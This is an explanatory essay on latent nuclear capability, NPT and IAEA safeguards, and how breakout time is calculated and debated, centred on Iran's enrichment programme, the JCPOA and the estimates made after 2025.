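# Latent Nuclear Capability and Breakout Time as Bargaining Assets in Arms Control

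## Fissile material, safeguards and the meaning of latent capability

Latent nuclear capability, or nuclear latency, is the technical capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to make them. It usually comes from plants that the state built, or says it built, to make fuel for power reactors. The same plants can also produce fissile material for a bomb, so other governments care about them long before a bomb exists. A state with this capability may gain a security guarantee, relief from sanctions or some caution from an enemy without building a weapon.

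In *When a Virtual Bomb May Be Better Than the Real Thing*, a New York Times article, Sanger (2004) quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world. ElBaradei said that if a government is really smart, "you don't need to develop a weapon, you just develop a capability", and he called this the best deterrence. He was describing a temptation rather than recommending it, and events since then have weakened the case for the idea. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Levite and Dalton (2026) observe that Iran's leaders could reasonably blame the Israeli and American attacks of 2025 and 2026 on their decision to stop short of the bomb.

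### Uranium, plutonium and the hardest step

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a lighter isotope (a variant of the same element with fewer neutrons) whose nuclei split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Because isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions, enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in mass. In a centrifuge plant, operators turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only very slightly, so plants link hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, with each stage passing its richer gas to the next.

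The enrichment levels in news reports and treaties are points along this one process. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and discards only uranium-238.

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left, including the same seven | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | Feed for enrichment plants, fuel for a few reactor types |
| About 4% | 175 | Fuel for most power reactors |
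| 20% | 35 | Some research reactors; highly enriched uranium begins here |
| 60% | About 12 | Iran's highest declared production level before the 2025 strikes |
| 90% | About 8 | Weapons-grade |

To enrich natural uranium to 90 percent uranium-235, a plant must remove about 992 of every 1,000 atoms, and it has removed 965 of them by the time it reaches 20 percent. Real plants also lose some uranium-235, and specialists measure the effort in separative work units rather than atoms, but the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) still puts the effort of reaching 20 percent at about nine-tenths of the effort of reaching 90. A stock of 20 percent uranium is therefore close to a weapon, although the percentage sounds low. For this reason, the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action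 (JCPOA), capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent.

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kilograms for plutonium. The Arms Control Association's brief gives 4 kilograms for plutonium, which is not the IAEA's figure. As the same brief points out, experienced states have built warheads with less than a significant quantity, so it is a yardstick for inspectors rather than a physical minimum.

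Plutonium, the other bomb material, barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it remains in the used fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste. A state needs a reprocessing plant to separate it. A country can therefore operate a dozen power reactors and still be a long way from a weapon if it imports fuel enriched to about 4 percent, which is too low for a bomb, and cannot extract the plutonium from its used fuel. For this reason, *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024), a study of states with latent nuclear capability, counts enrichment and reprocessing plants but not reactors alone.

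Fuhrmann describes three steps in making a nuclear weapon: obtaining the fissile material, turning it into an explosive device, and fitting the device to a missile or other means of delivery. He reports wide agreement that the first is by far the hardest. Levite and Dalton give a second reason to monitor the material, because outsiders can see and count it better than anything else in a weapons effort. Weaponization, the work that turns fissile material into a usable and deliverable weapon, is easier to hide and much harder to measure. But a programme's slowest step could in principle be one that outsiders can't observe, in which case a careful count of centrifuges would be misleading.

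### The treaty bargain and what inspectors check

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force since 1970, is the main legal constraint on latent nuclear capability, though it restricts fissile material rather lightly. Five states that had already tested weapons (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) kept them and undertook to negotiate toward disarmament. Every other member promised "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal.

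The treaty does not define "manufacture". Levite and Dalton argue that the negotiators understood what this omission allowed. Many governments would renounce the bomb only if they kept the option of building it later. The treaty gave them that option by letting a member withdraw on national security grounds at three months' notice and keep its plants and stocks. The arrangement looked tolerable because weapons-grade material seemed hard to make and harder to conceal, and because few non-nuclear states seemed likely to stockpile it. Centrifuge technology has since spread, and Levite and Dalton think that states can now build and run enrichment plants far more covertly than the negotiators imagined.

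The sharpest legal dispute concerns Article IV, which protects the "inalienable right" of all members to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". Iran reads this as a right to enrich. In 2004 Sanger recorded Iranian officials making that argument and adding that Japan did the same thing. Their case is stronger because the wording is broad and the treaty bans no civilian technology by name. American governments have generally replied that the article never mentions enrichment and covers only activity that conforms with the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, so a state that has hidden nuclear work from inspectors has a weak claim. From 2006 the UN Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, whatever Article IV might otherwise allow.

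Much of this dispute comes from confusing what a treaty permits with what it guarantees. The most natural reading is that a member in good standing may enrich uranium, but no supplier has to sell it the equipment and the Security Council can still order it to stop. ElBaradei seems to have read the text in much the same way, since in remarks reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2006) he asked for an addition to the treaty that would limit the acquisition of enrichment and reprocessing. He argued that a country "sitting on an enrichment factory" could have a weapon within a couple of months if its sense of security changed. Without such a limit in the treaty, political decisions have treated countries differently. Levite and Dalton note that the United States consented to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing in 1988 but has not given South Korea an equivalent permission.

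Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material and facilities. A state declares what material it holds and where. Inspectors then use measurements, seals, cameras and visits to check whether the declaration is correct (the material is there) and complete (the state has left nothing out). They aim to detect any diversion to weapons early enough to allow a response. Safeguards do not limit how much nuclear material a state may produce or how highly it may enrich uranium. A state that enriches uranium to 60 percent at a declared plant and accounts for all of it has met its accounting obligations.

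The agency's remit is also limited to nuclear material and related activities. According to Levite and Dalton, it has no routine mandate to investigate warhead design, missiles or military planning unless the Security Council grants one in a particular case. They worry that a state could use IAEA reports as certified proof of how far it has come and how lawfully it got there. Jeffrey Lewis, who runs the website Arms Control Wonk, is more hopeful. His *Latent Deterrents in Iran and North Korea* (2004) contends that IAEA oversight can sometimes lead a government to settle for a latent deterrent instead of a real one. Both views can be right, because inspection that makes it respectable to stop short of the bomb also lends respectability to the capability a state has already built.

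### What counts as latent capability

Published definitions of latency differ mainly over whether to include intent. *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, a workshop report by Pilat, a specialist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines it by capacity alone, as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills for nuclear weapons, without full weaponization. The Strategist's *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* calls for a definition that includes both capability and intent. Levite and Dalton reserve the word for capabilities that accumulate as an unintended by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, with no plan for a weapons option.

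It is better to leave intention out of the definition of latent capability. Under Levite and Dalton's wording, a state would stop being latent once its cabinet began to value the option, even if its centrifuges had not changed. Under The Strategist's wording, outsiders would have to establish what a state's leaders want before they could classify its factories. A clearer definition is that a state is latent if it has no nuclear weapon, can itself produce enough weapons-usable uranium or plutonium for one, and has the scientific and industrial base to turn that material into a weapon.

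The second part decides most cases, and a working enrichment or reprocessing plant of reasonable size satisfies it. Size matters because Fuhrmann's data on such facilities range from laboratory equipment to commercial plants, and staff who have separated a few grams in a laboratory have learned something but are still far from producing a significant quantity. A state that loses its plants but keeps a stock of highly enriched uranium is harder to classify, because it has the material for a few weapons but no way of making more.

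Nuclear hedging, unlike latent capability, is a policy of deliberately keeping the option to build weapons without deciding to build them. In *Never Say Never Again*, a 2003 article in *International Security*, Levite used the idea to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters feared in the 1960s never appeared. Analysts had tended to sort governments into those pursuing the bomb and those giving it up. Levite treated hedging as a separate strategy between the two. He credited the United States above all with creating a political climate in which governments found restraint worthwhile, but warned that some might abandon it.

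Fuhrmann's reading of the history supports treating hedging as a category. He finds few governments that fully committed to building a bomb and then turned back. Most that seem to have done so look more like hedgers that never committed. His main exception is Iraq between 1981 and 1991, where it took a lost war and intrusive inspections to end the effort. A hedger needs at least some of the relevant capacity or a plan to get it, but a state can have latent capability without hedging.

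An active weapons programme starts from a decision to build, as the wartime Manhattan Project and Iraq's effort in the 1980s did. Particularly in its early years, such a programme may have less usable capacity than a latent state with a large fuel industry, which is another reason to distinguish active programmes from latent capability.

Threshold status is harder to define. For Levite and Dalton, a threshold state is one that could have a first nuclear explosive device about three to six months after its leaders decided to go ahead. They look for progress in fissile material, weaponization, delivery vehicles, military preparation and policy, though not equal progress in each. They also require that the state intend to reach this position, have a plan for going further quickly, and have some idea of how to exploit the position politically. Threshold status in this sense is the most advanced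 form of hedging. A state that has manufactured the cores and components of a weapon, even if it stores them separately, has arguably gone past the threshold, as India and Pakistan had in the 1990s, when each needed only hours or days to assemble a bomb.

### Capacity and intention in four countries

Inspectors can measure plants and stocks, but analysts have to infer what leaders want from archives, intelligence and speeches, and their inferences have often been poor. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that both intelligence estimates and academic studies had been too alarmist, mistaking activity that had other motives for a determination to get the bomb. Japan, Germany, Brazil and Iran all have, or recently had, latent capability, but the evidence about what they want from it varies greatly in age and quality.

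Japan easily passes the capacity test. Levite and Dalton say that it has had many of the necessary capabilities, especially reprocessing, since the 1970s and could probably develop weapons within months. Timing alone would make it a threshold state, but they hesitate to call it one because they see little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. The evidence for such plans consists largely of remarks. Fuhrmann cites two former defence ministers who credited Japan's technology with deterrent value, and an unnamed defence official who predicted that a North Korean missile landing on Japanese soil would set off a weapons effort. Politicians may well value this by-product of their energy industry without having a policy of preserving it as a deterrent. In 2025 Japan's prime minister announced a review of the country's long-standing non-nuclear principles, drawing considerable domestic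 opposition.

Fuhrmann lists Germany, Japan and Brazil among the states that could build nuclear weapons but choose not to. Germany's capability depends little on power reactors. It shut its last ones in 2023, but the enrichment plant at Gronau, which belongs to the British, Dutch and German company Urenco, kept operating. Evidence that Germans wanted a weapons option comes mostly from the Cold War. Levite and Dalton name West Germany among the NATO members that explored one most seriously, and they connect its restraint to the American guarantee and NATO's arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons. Germany's present capacity rests on a multinational commercial business, and its intentions can't be inferred from the enrichment equipment.

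The documentary evidence is better for Brazil. Fuhrmann describes a secret 1978 paper in which the country's National Security Council said that the capacity to make weapons increased Brazil's bargaining power. Brazil also prepared two shafts for nuclear tests, never used them, and sealed the site in 1990. This is strong evidence of hedging, but it is more than thirty years old. Today the Brazilian navy runs an enrichment facility intended to supply both power reactors and a nuclear-powered submarine, and Brazil's safeguards agreement allows the country to withdraw material from inspection for submarine fuel. Brazil still has the capacity, but the old documents can't show whether anyone in its government now wants the option of building weapons.

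Outsiders have examined both questions most closely in Iran. Before the strikes of 2025 it was, according to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and it had accumulated several significant quantities for which Levite and Dalton find no plausible civil purpose. Iranian officials publicised this progress. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the country to a manufacturer that has made a car's gearbox and engine. *Iran's Nuclear Threshold Challenge* (Dalton and Levite 2024) cites such talk as a sign that Iranian officials already behaved as if they had a threshold capability. Such statements are hard to interpret, though, because a government may exaggerate its progress towards a bomb to gain leverage or understate it to avoid attack.

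American intelligence agencies assessed Iran's technical capability separately from its intentions. As the Arms Control Association recounts, they concluded in 2007 that Iran had the technical competence to build a bomb but had not taken the political decision to do so. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in 2016 that Iran faced no insurmountable technical barriers and showed no sign of intending to go ahead. Fuhrmann sees strong evidence of a weapons programme in the late 1980s and the 1990s, and real dispute about Iran's aims after 2003. Iran has therefore been described in at least two ways, as a state pursuing a weapon and as one that could build a weapon but had not decided to, and its growing stock of centrifuges was not enough by itself to show which description applied.

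Levite and Dalton propose to narrow the uncertainty by asking whether each activity's scale and timing fit its stated purpose, whether separate activities together form a known route to a weapon, and whether the programme has the ordinary features of a civil one, such as normal attention to safety and liability. These questions can expose an implausible cover story, but they are less useful when a leadership has not decided whether to build a weapon or changes its mind. According to Levite and Dalton, Israel attacked in June 2025 after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold it had reached a few years before.

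## How breakout time is measured and what it leaves out

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon, starting from its current machines and stocks. Governments dealing with Iran came to rely on this figure because they could not measure Iran's intentions but could calculate breakout time largely from inspection reports. American officials used it to set their aims in the talks that led to the JCPOA, and supporters and critics of the agreement then argued over whether it was long enough. The figure is partly a technical measurement, but it also depends on assumptions about how well the machines work, how much material a bomb needs and what the state would do once it decided to go ahead.

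### The calculation

An analyst begins with a target amount, usually the IAEA's significant quantity or something near it, and then looks at the feedstock, the uranium that the state would put into its centrifuges. The target and the enrichment of the feedstock largely determine how much separative work the plant must do, measured in separative work units (SWU). The plant's yearly output is the number of machines multiplied by what each can do in a year. The last input is set-up time, for installing machines or preparing a plant to enrich to a higher level. Put together:

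breakout time = set-up time + separative work ÷ (number of machines × yearly output of each)

In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a 2015 Washington Institute fact sheet, former IAEA deputy director-general Olli Heinonen calculated how long Iran would need to enrich natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. The enrichment takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran then had about 9,000 working IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model, each capable of up to 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 of a year, so Heinonen estimated a breakout time of six to seven months, excluding set-up time.

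Breakout estimates are sensitive to small changes in their inputs. At 0.75 SWU per machine, the bottom of Heinonen's range for the IR-1, the same plant would need almost nine months. Iran had another 9,000 or so IR-1s that were not operating, and switching them on would have cut the time to about three months. Iran could also have reached about three months with only the original 9,000, by feeding them its stock of reactor-grade uranium, which was already enriched to 3.5 percent.

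### Separative work

The standard formula for separative work, which Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces to wartime research by the physicists Paul Dirac, Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, is:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P is the mass of the product in kilograms, F is the mass of the feed, and W is the mass of the waste, or tails. The lowercase letters p, f and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, so 90 percent is 0.9. V is the value function, x is whichever of the three fractions is put into it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Since no uranium disappears, the feed must equal the product plus the tails (F = P + W), and the same is true of the uranium-235 (F × f = P × p + W × w). Once an analyst has chosen the three fractions and the amount of product, these two equations determine F and W, with F = P × (p − w) ÷ (f − w).

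The value function is zero for an even mixture of two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. Natural uranium, which is almost all uranium-238, has a value of about 4.9 per kilogram. Tails containing 0.3 percent uranium-235 are purer and have a value of about 5.8 per kilogram. An enrichment plant splits a batch of uranium into two with a higher total value, and the separative work is the increase.

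Suppose a plant must make 100 kilograms of 90 percent enriched uranium from 54 percent feed, leaving tails at 0.3 percent. It needs 167 kilograms of feed and leaves 67 kilograms of tails. The product adds 176 SWU to the total and the tails add 387, while the feed subtracts only 2 because it is close to an even mixture of uranium-235 and uranium-238. The total is roughly 560 SWU.

Fuchs and Peierls derived the value function, V, from the change in entropy, a measure of disorder, when a device shifts the composition of a mixture very slightly. They divided that change by x(1 − x), which reflects how many pairs of molecules in the mixture contain one of each isotope, because they reasoned that a device does useful work only on unlike pairs. V is the function whose second derivative is 1 ÷ (x(1 − x))². Bernstein accepts the function, as everyone in the field does, but says he cannot see why the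 reasoning about pairs applies to a centrifuge, which acts on single molecules. He also warns that the formula gives the minimum work for a separation and that "the actual work is quite another story". Some of the later disagreements between analysts come from how they deal with the difference between minimum and actual work.

### Why stocks matter more than machines

After the strikes of June 2025, Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, estimated how long secret plants of various sizes would take to enrich enough uranium for five weapons.

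| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Separative work (SWU) | Time with 3,132 centrifuges | Time with 1,566 | Time with 1,044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 | 19,463.8 | 496 days | 992 days | 1,535 days |
| "Up to" 5% | 2,135.7 | 5,987.0 | 153 days | 305 days | 473 days |
| "Up to" 60% | 167.0 | 560.5 | 15 days | 29 days | 45 days |

The last row shows the calculation above. Iran Watch assumes 20 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, in gas form, for each weapon, and tails of 0.3 percent. Because the IAEA reports stocks as enriched "up to" a given level, Iran Watch uses the lower figures of 54 and 4.5 percent for the feed. It assumes a mix of three advanced centrifuge models, two producing 4 SWU a year and the third 6.6, all running without interruption. It leaves out the time to build the plant and install the machines, which could be long.

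On these figures, cutting the number of centrifuges by two-thirds triples breakout time, and starting from natural uranium instead of 60 percent material multiplies it by about 35. A state with 1,044 centrifuges and a stock of 60 percent uranium would need six and a half weeks, while a state with three times as many centrifuges but only natural uranium would need well over a year. Breaking out in 15 days from natural uranium would take almost 109,000 of these centrifuges, about six times the total of all types that Iran was operating before the strikes.

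The 60 percent route begins with 167 kilograms, while the natural-uranium route begins with more than 22 tonnes, because earlier enrichment has removed most of the uranium-238 from the 60 percent material. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser have called low-enriched uranium "stored enrichment work". The phrase fits any enriched stock, because a later breakout can use the work that centrifuges did months or years before.

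Other assumptions produce the same pattern. In another note for the Washington Institute, Simon Henderson used a spreadsheet by the American physicist Richard Garwin, with tails of 0.4 percent, to calculate the work needed per kilogram of 90 percent uranium. Starting from natural uranium took 170 SWU, from 3.67 percent material 63, and from 19.75 percent material 18. Henderson then showed that a 6,000 SWU-a-year plant fed with the 19.75 percent material could in theory produce one significant quantity a month.

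That rate holds only while the stock lasts. Twelve significant quantities would use up more than 1.5 tonnes of 19.75 percent uranium, and in May 2025 Iran had 274.5 kilograms enriched to around that level. A short breakout time for the first weapon therefore does not mean that later ones would follow at the same speed.

### Why estimates differ

Independent analysts use the same formula and take most of their counts of centrifuges and uranium stocks from the same IAEA reports. They disagree about what the reports don't specify and how much material is enough for a weapon.

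Heinonen's target was about 27 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, which contains roughly the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in the IAEA's significant quantity. Albright and Burkhard's 2020 report for the Institute for Science and International Security, *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, uses 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in total. Iran Watch uses 20 kilograms and expects about a fifth of that to be lost in manufacture. Enriching natural uranium to meet these targets would take about 5,300, 4,900 and 3,900 SWU respectively, at Iran Watch's rate of about 195 SWU per kilogram. The same plant would need 35 percent longer to meet Heinonen's target than to meet Iran Watch's.

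Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the significant quantity already allows for losses in manufacture and helps determine how often inspectors visit. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower number, it would have to inspect about twice as often at its members' expense, so the choice is partly political.

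Analysts also disagree about how well the centrifuges perform. Governments and the companies that sell enrichment keep centrifuge data secret. The IR-1 is the exception, because the IAEA reported on it for more than a decade and, according to the Arms Control Association, the United States reportedly ran its own set to test its assumptions. Less is public about the newer models. In 2013 the Institute for Science and International Security had to assume a range of 3 to 5 SWU a year for each IR-2m, Iran's next model. As a result, its breakout estimate for a secret plant with 3,000 of them, fed with uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, ranged from 2.2 to 4.5 months.

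Albright and Burkhard think the textbook formula gives times that are far too short when applied directly to Iran. It describes an ideal arrangement of centrifuges in which no separation is wasted, and Iran's plants were far from ideal. They correct for this with computer simulations that the institute ran with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia, and call the result a "credible worst-case estimate". Iran Watch uses a commercial calculator published by the enrichment company Urenco and presents its results as theoretical minimums. Neither group is predicting how long Iran would actually take, although news reports often treat the figures as predictions.

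Sometimes the available data are too coarse for a precise breakout estimate. In February 2020 Iran had about 1,100 kilograms of usable low-enriched uranium gas, but the IAEA's reports did not give its exact enrichment. If it was 4.5 percent, 900 kilograms would be enough to produce the material for one weapon, and Albright and Burkhard estimated a breakout time of 3.1 months. If it was 3.5 percent, Iran would need 1,250 kilograms. Making up the shortage from natural uranium, along with some set-up time, raised the estimate to 4.6 months. They published the average, 3.8 months.

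The assumption with the largest political consequences was that Iran would not reinstall its stored IR-2m centrifuges during a breakout. Under the JCPOA, Iran had moved about 1,000 of them into IAEA-monitored storage. Albright and Burkhard calculate that if Iran reinstalled only its old IR-1s, it would have needed 12.4 months when the agreement took effect, almost exactly the official American figure. If it also reinstalled the IR-2ms, the time fell to seven or eight months. They report that senior Energy Department officials privately confirmed leaving the IR-2ms out. The assumption was not obviously safe, since Iran brought back a set of IR-2ms in 2019, early in its breaches of the agreement.

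The published estimates can be compared for five periods. The official figures come from successive papers by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. These include *Iran's Nuclear Program* and *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) gives the estimate of zero, and *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) gives the Iran Watch figure.

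| Period | US officials | Albright and Burkhard | Iran Watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the JCPOA took effect | 2 to 3 months | 2.2 months | |
| JCPOA limits in force, 2016 | 12 months | 12.4 months, or 7 to 8 with stored IR-2ms | |
| February 2020 | | 3.8 months (range 3.1 to 4.6) | |
| 2022 to 2023 | As little as 1 week (March 2022); 10 to 15 days (March 2023) | Zero (June 2022) | |
| May to June 2025 | Probably less than 1 week | | About 1 week, for five weapons |

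The estimates differ less than the public argument over them suggests. The estimate of zero appears to be an exception only because it uses a different endpoint. By June 2022 Iran had 43.1 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, slightly more than a significant quantity, and Albright and Burkhard counted this as enough for an explosive without further enrichment. They added that reaching 90 percent would take a few weeks using a few of Iran's advanced cascades. Their 2020 definition required weapons-grade uranium, so by that definition the breakout time was a few weeks rather than zero.

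By 2025, enrichment itself accounted for very little of Iran's estimated breakout time. Lincy and Milhollin calculated that Iran's main plants could together produce about 130 SWU a day, and that turning the 60 percent stock into one weapon's worth of material would take only 96 SWU, less than a day's work at full capacity. The official estimate of under a week presumably consisted mostly of preparation time and an allowance for problems, which are the parts outsiders know least about. The 96 SWU figure also depended on how much uranium-235 was left in the discarded tails. Lincy and Milhollin assumed 1 percent, while Iran Watch's later table assumed 0.3 percent, which raises the work to 112 SWU.

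### From material to a weapon

Breakout time measures only how long a state would need to produce enough enriched gas for a weapon. The state must still carry out weaponization, and estimates of how long that would take Iran vary much more than estimates of enrichment time. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but he didn't explain his assumptions. In 2022, a State Department official had estimated about a year. According to the Arms Control Association, a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 gave two years. Albright and Burkhard thought that Iran could test a device or field a crude weapon within six months but would need a year or two to put one on a missile. Much of the variation comes from using different end points, since a test device, a crude bomb and a missile warhead are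 very different things to build.

According to the Congressional Research Service, American intelligence agencies estimated when the JCPOA talks ended that weaponization would take Iran a year, and they assumed that this work could proceed while the centrifuges were running. The total time to a weapon is then roughly the longer of the breakout time and the weaponization time, rather than their sum. On these estimates, Iran needed about a year in total both before the agreement, when producing the material would have taken two to three months, and under it, when producing the material would have taken a year.

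So by the government's own figures, the JCPOA hardly changed the earliest date at which Iran could have a bomb. It may have delayed that date somewhat, because the last steps of weaponization require the fissile material itself. But its main effect was to lengthen the part of the work that inspectors could see from two or three months to a year. This was a real benefit, but public debate often confused it with keeping Iran a year further from a weapon.

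The best argument for leaving weaponization out of breakout time is that outsiders can see little of it. Albright and Burkhard add that Iran may have been doing some of the work for years, and that once it had the material for a weapon, other governments might learn nothing more until it tested one.

Critics also object that breakout time counts the material for only one bomb, which would be of little use. Gary Gambill, writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in 2015, distinguished nominal breakout time, for one bomb's worth of material, from effective breakout time, which runs until a state can be reasonably sure of having a weapon it can deploy. A state would need to test a device to convince others that it worked, and the test would use up its only one. Two weapons' worth of material would be enough only if the test worked, and Gambill considered even three a gamble. The Arms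 Control Association also thinks it very unlikely that Iran would break out for one untested bomb. Gambill, who opposed the deal then taking shape, thought that Iran was further from a usable weapon than the administration implied and that there was time to press for better terms. The Arms Control Association instead concluded that the longer path left more time for diplomacy and weakened the case for military action.

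The complaint is weaker for a state with a large stock of 60 percent uranium than it was in 2015. Albright and Burkhard estimated that in June 2022 Iran could have had material for a second weapon within a month, a third within six weeks, a fourth in just under three months and a fifth in six months. By June 2025, Lincy and Milhollin put the time for all five at about a week. The breakout time for one weapon barely changed, because it was already close to its minimum, while the stock of 60 percent uranium grew more than ninefold. A schedule of how much material a state could have by each date would have shown the change, which a single breakout time could not.

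### Plants outside the count

The official estimates assume that Iran would use its declared plants. American intelligence agencies long thought Iran would be more likely to produce the material at undeclared sites, known as sneak-out, because inspectors would almost certainly notice a dash at the declared ones. The number at the centre of the JCPOA debate therefore applied to the route the government considered less likely. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the breakout concept "does not accurately measure" Iran's weapons capability. The October edition of the same paper says, more mildly and probably more fairly, that the estimate "did not completely measure" it.

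A secret plant could work quickly once it was running. Albright and Burkhard estimated in 2020 that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, fed with low-enriched uranium made elsewhere, would have a breakout time of 3.1 months, slightly less than their estimate for all the declared plants at the time. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that such a plant might fit into about 32,000 square feet, roughly the size of two professional ice hockey rinks. More powerful centrifuges shorten breakout time at declared sites and, because they allow a smaller building, also make undeclared sites harder to find.

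Heinonen called sneak-out the hardest violation to detect, and past cases support him. Western intelligence missed the Soviet centrifuge programme for years. Outsiders were also slow to notice the Iraqi and Libyan programmes, and were surprised by Syria's reactor and North Korea's centrifuge plant. However, neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described any evidence that Iran is producing fissile material in secret. Analysts can estimate how long a hidden plant would take to produce such material, but unless they know when it began, they cannot use that estimate to set a date by which anyone must act.

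Still, limits that lengthen breakout time also help against sneak-out. Capping the declared stock slows both routes because a secret plant that has to start with natural uranium needs far more feed, time and machines than one that can draw on a large stock. Counting centrifuges also helps against both, if inspectors start with a complete count. Heinonen wanted the IAEA to establish the total number and location of Iran's centrifuges as a baseline, but Gambill doubted that the negotiators would obtain one.

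Heinonen also described "creep-out", slow growth beyond agreed limits with no single act that looks like a dash. Under the 2013 interim agreement, Iran's stock of 3.5 percent enriched uranium gas was supposed to stay below 7.5 tonnes, but he found no IAEA report from the following period that showed it below that limit. Each small excess slightly shortens breakout time, and it is hard to say which one should trigger a response.

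### Capacity and intention

The Arms Control Association's most important objection is that breakout time measures what a state could do but is easily mistaken for a prediction of what it will do. Iran's breakout time fell by more than half between 2019 and 2020. Yet Iran told the IAEA about its steps in advance, kept them reversible, and offered to undo them in return for sanctions relief. The State Department found at the time that Iran was not engaged in the key activities for designing a weapon. Iran was using the steps to bargain, but an observer could have mistaken the fall in breakout time for a dash to build a weapon.

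Eric Brewer, a former National Intelligence Council official quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2022), thought Iran "unlikely" to attempt a breakout even with a breakout time of less than a year. Official estimates then put that time at about a week or two from March 2022 until the strikes of June 2025, yet the public American assessment in 2025 was still that Iran was not building a weapon. This suggests that a short breakout time is not by itself a strong reason to break out. However, fear of attack may have held Iran back, in which case its restraint could have ended quickly.

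Even analysts who put great weight on breakout time consider other measures too. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Iran Threat Geiger Counter* scores Iran on six measures, including hostile actions, lack of transparency and weaponization work. In 2024, breakout time accounted for 30 of the 157 points.

The Arms Control Association also worries that a short breakout time can become an argument for a military strike if officials come to believe that they must stop a state before it has one significant quantity. In the association's view, a strike would only delay the programme and might persuade the state that it needed a bomb after all.

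### A window for response

Defenders of the measure mostly concede these points but say it was never meant to predict when Iran would have a bomb. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the goal of one year was to leave enough time "to generate an international response". The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* describes the aim as making breakout harder and less attractive, since no agreement could make it impossible. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the concept helped quantify American goals and organise the bargaining over centrifuges and uranium stocks. Negotiators could use breakout time to compare the effect of a thousand extra centrifuges with that of extra kilograms of uranium, and so trade one limit against another.

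Whether a year is long enough depends on how long detection takes. Heinonen divides breakout time into detection time and action time. If Iran did not try to hide a violation, the IAEA would notice within two weeks at worst, and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did try to hide it, inspectors would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse and at least another month to confirm. With a breakout time of twelve months, that would leave nine months to respond. Before the JCPOA, when breakout time was two or three months, Iran would have had the material by the time the laboratory confirmed the violation. On this reasoning, lengthening breakout time from two months to twelve is worth much more than lengthening it from twelve to twenty-two.

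The measure is also more reliable for comparisons than its critics sometimes allow. If the target and assumptions stay the same, an estimate can show the direction and rough size of a change even when the absolute time is wrong. All the published estimates agree that the JCPOA lengthened Iran's breakout time several times over and that its collapse reversed this. Comparisons over many years are weaker because engineers keep what they have learned even if machines are removed and uranium is shipped out. American officials said that if Iran had returned to the JCPOA's limits, its breakout time would have been less than the original year because of its experience with better centrifuges. *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, raised the same concern about that experience and about Iran's production of uranium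 enriched to 60 percent. The calculation also depends on data from inspectors, so there has been no comparable public figure for Iran since they left in June 2025.

Gambill thought the extra time would be of little use even if the figure was right. He argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb Iran's enrichment plants, so a longer period would help only diplomacy, and he doubted that diplomacy could stop a government that had already begun racing to build a bomb. A short breakout time might even deter Iran better, in his view, because Iran would expect an immediate attack instead of months of international discussion. He also cited Gary Samore, Obama's former coordinator on weapons of mass destruction, who said the administration needed the one-year figure to persuade Congress and allies to support the deal. The State Department official partly agreed, calling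 the breakout timeline "an important political yardstick".

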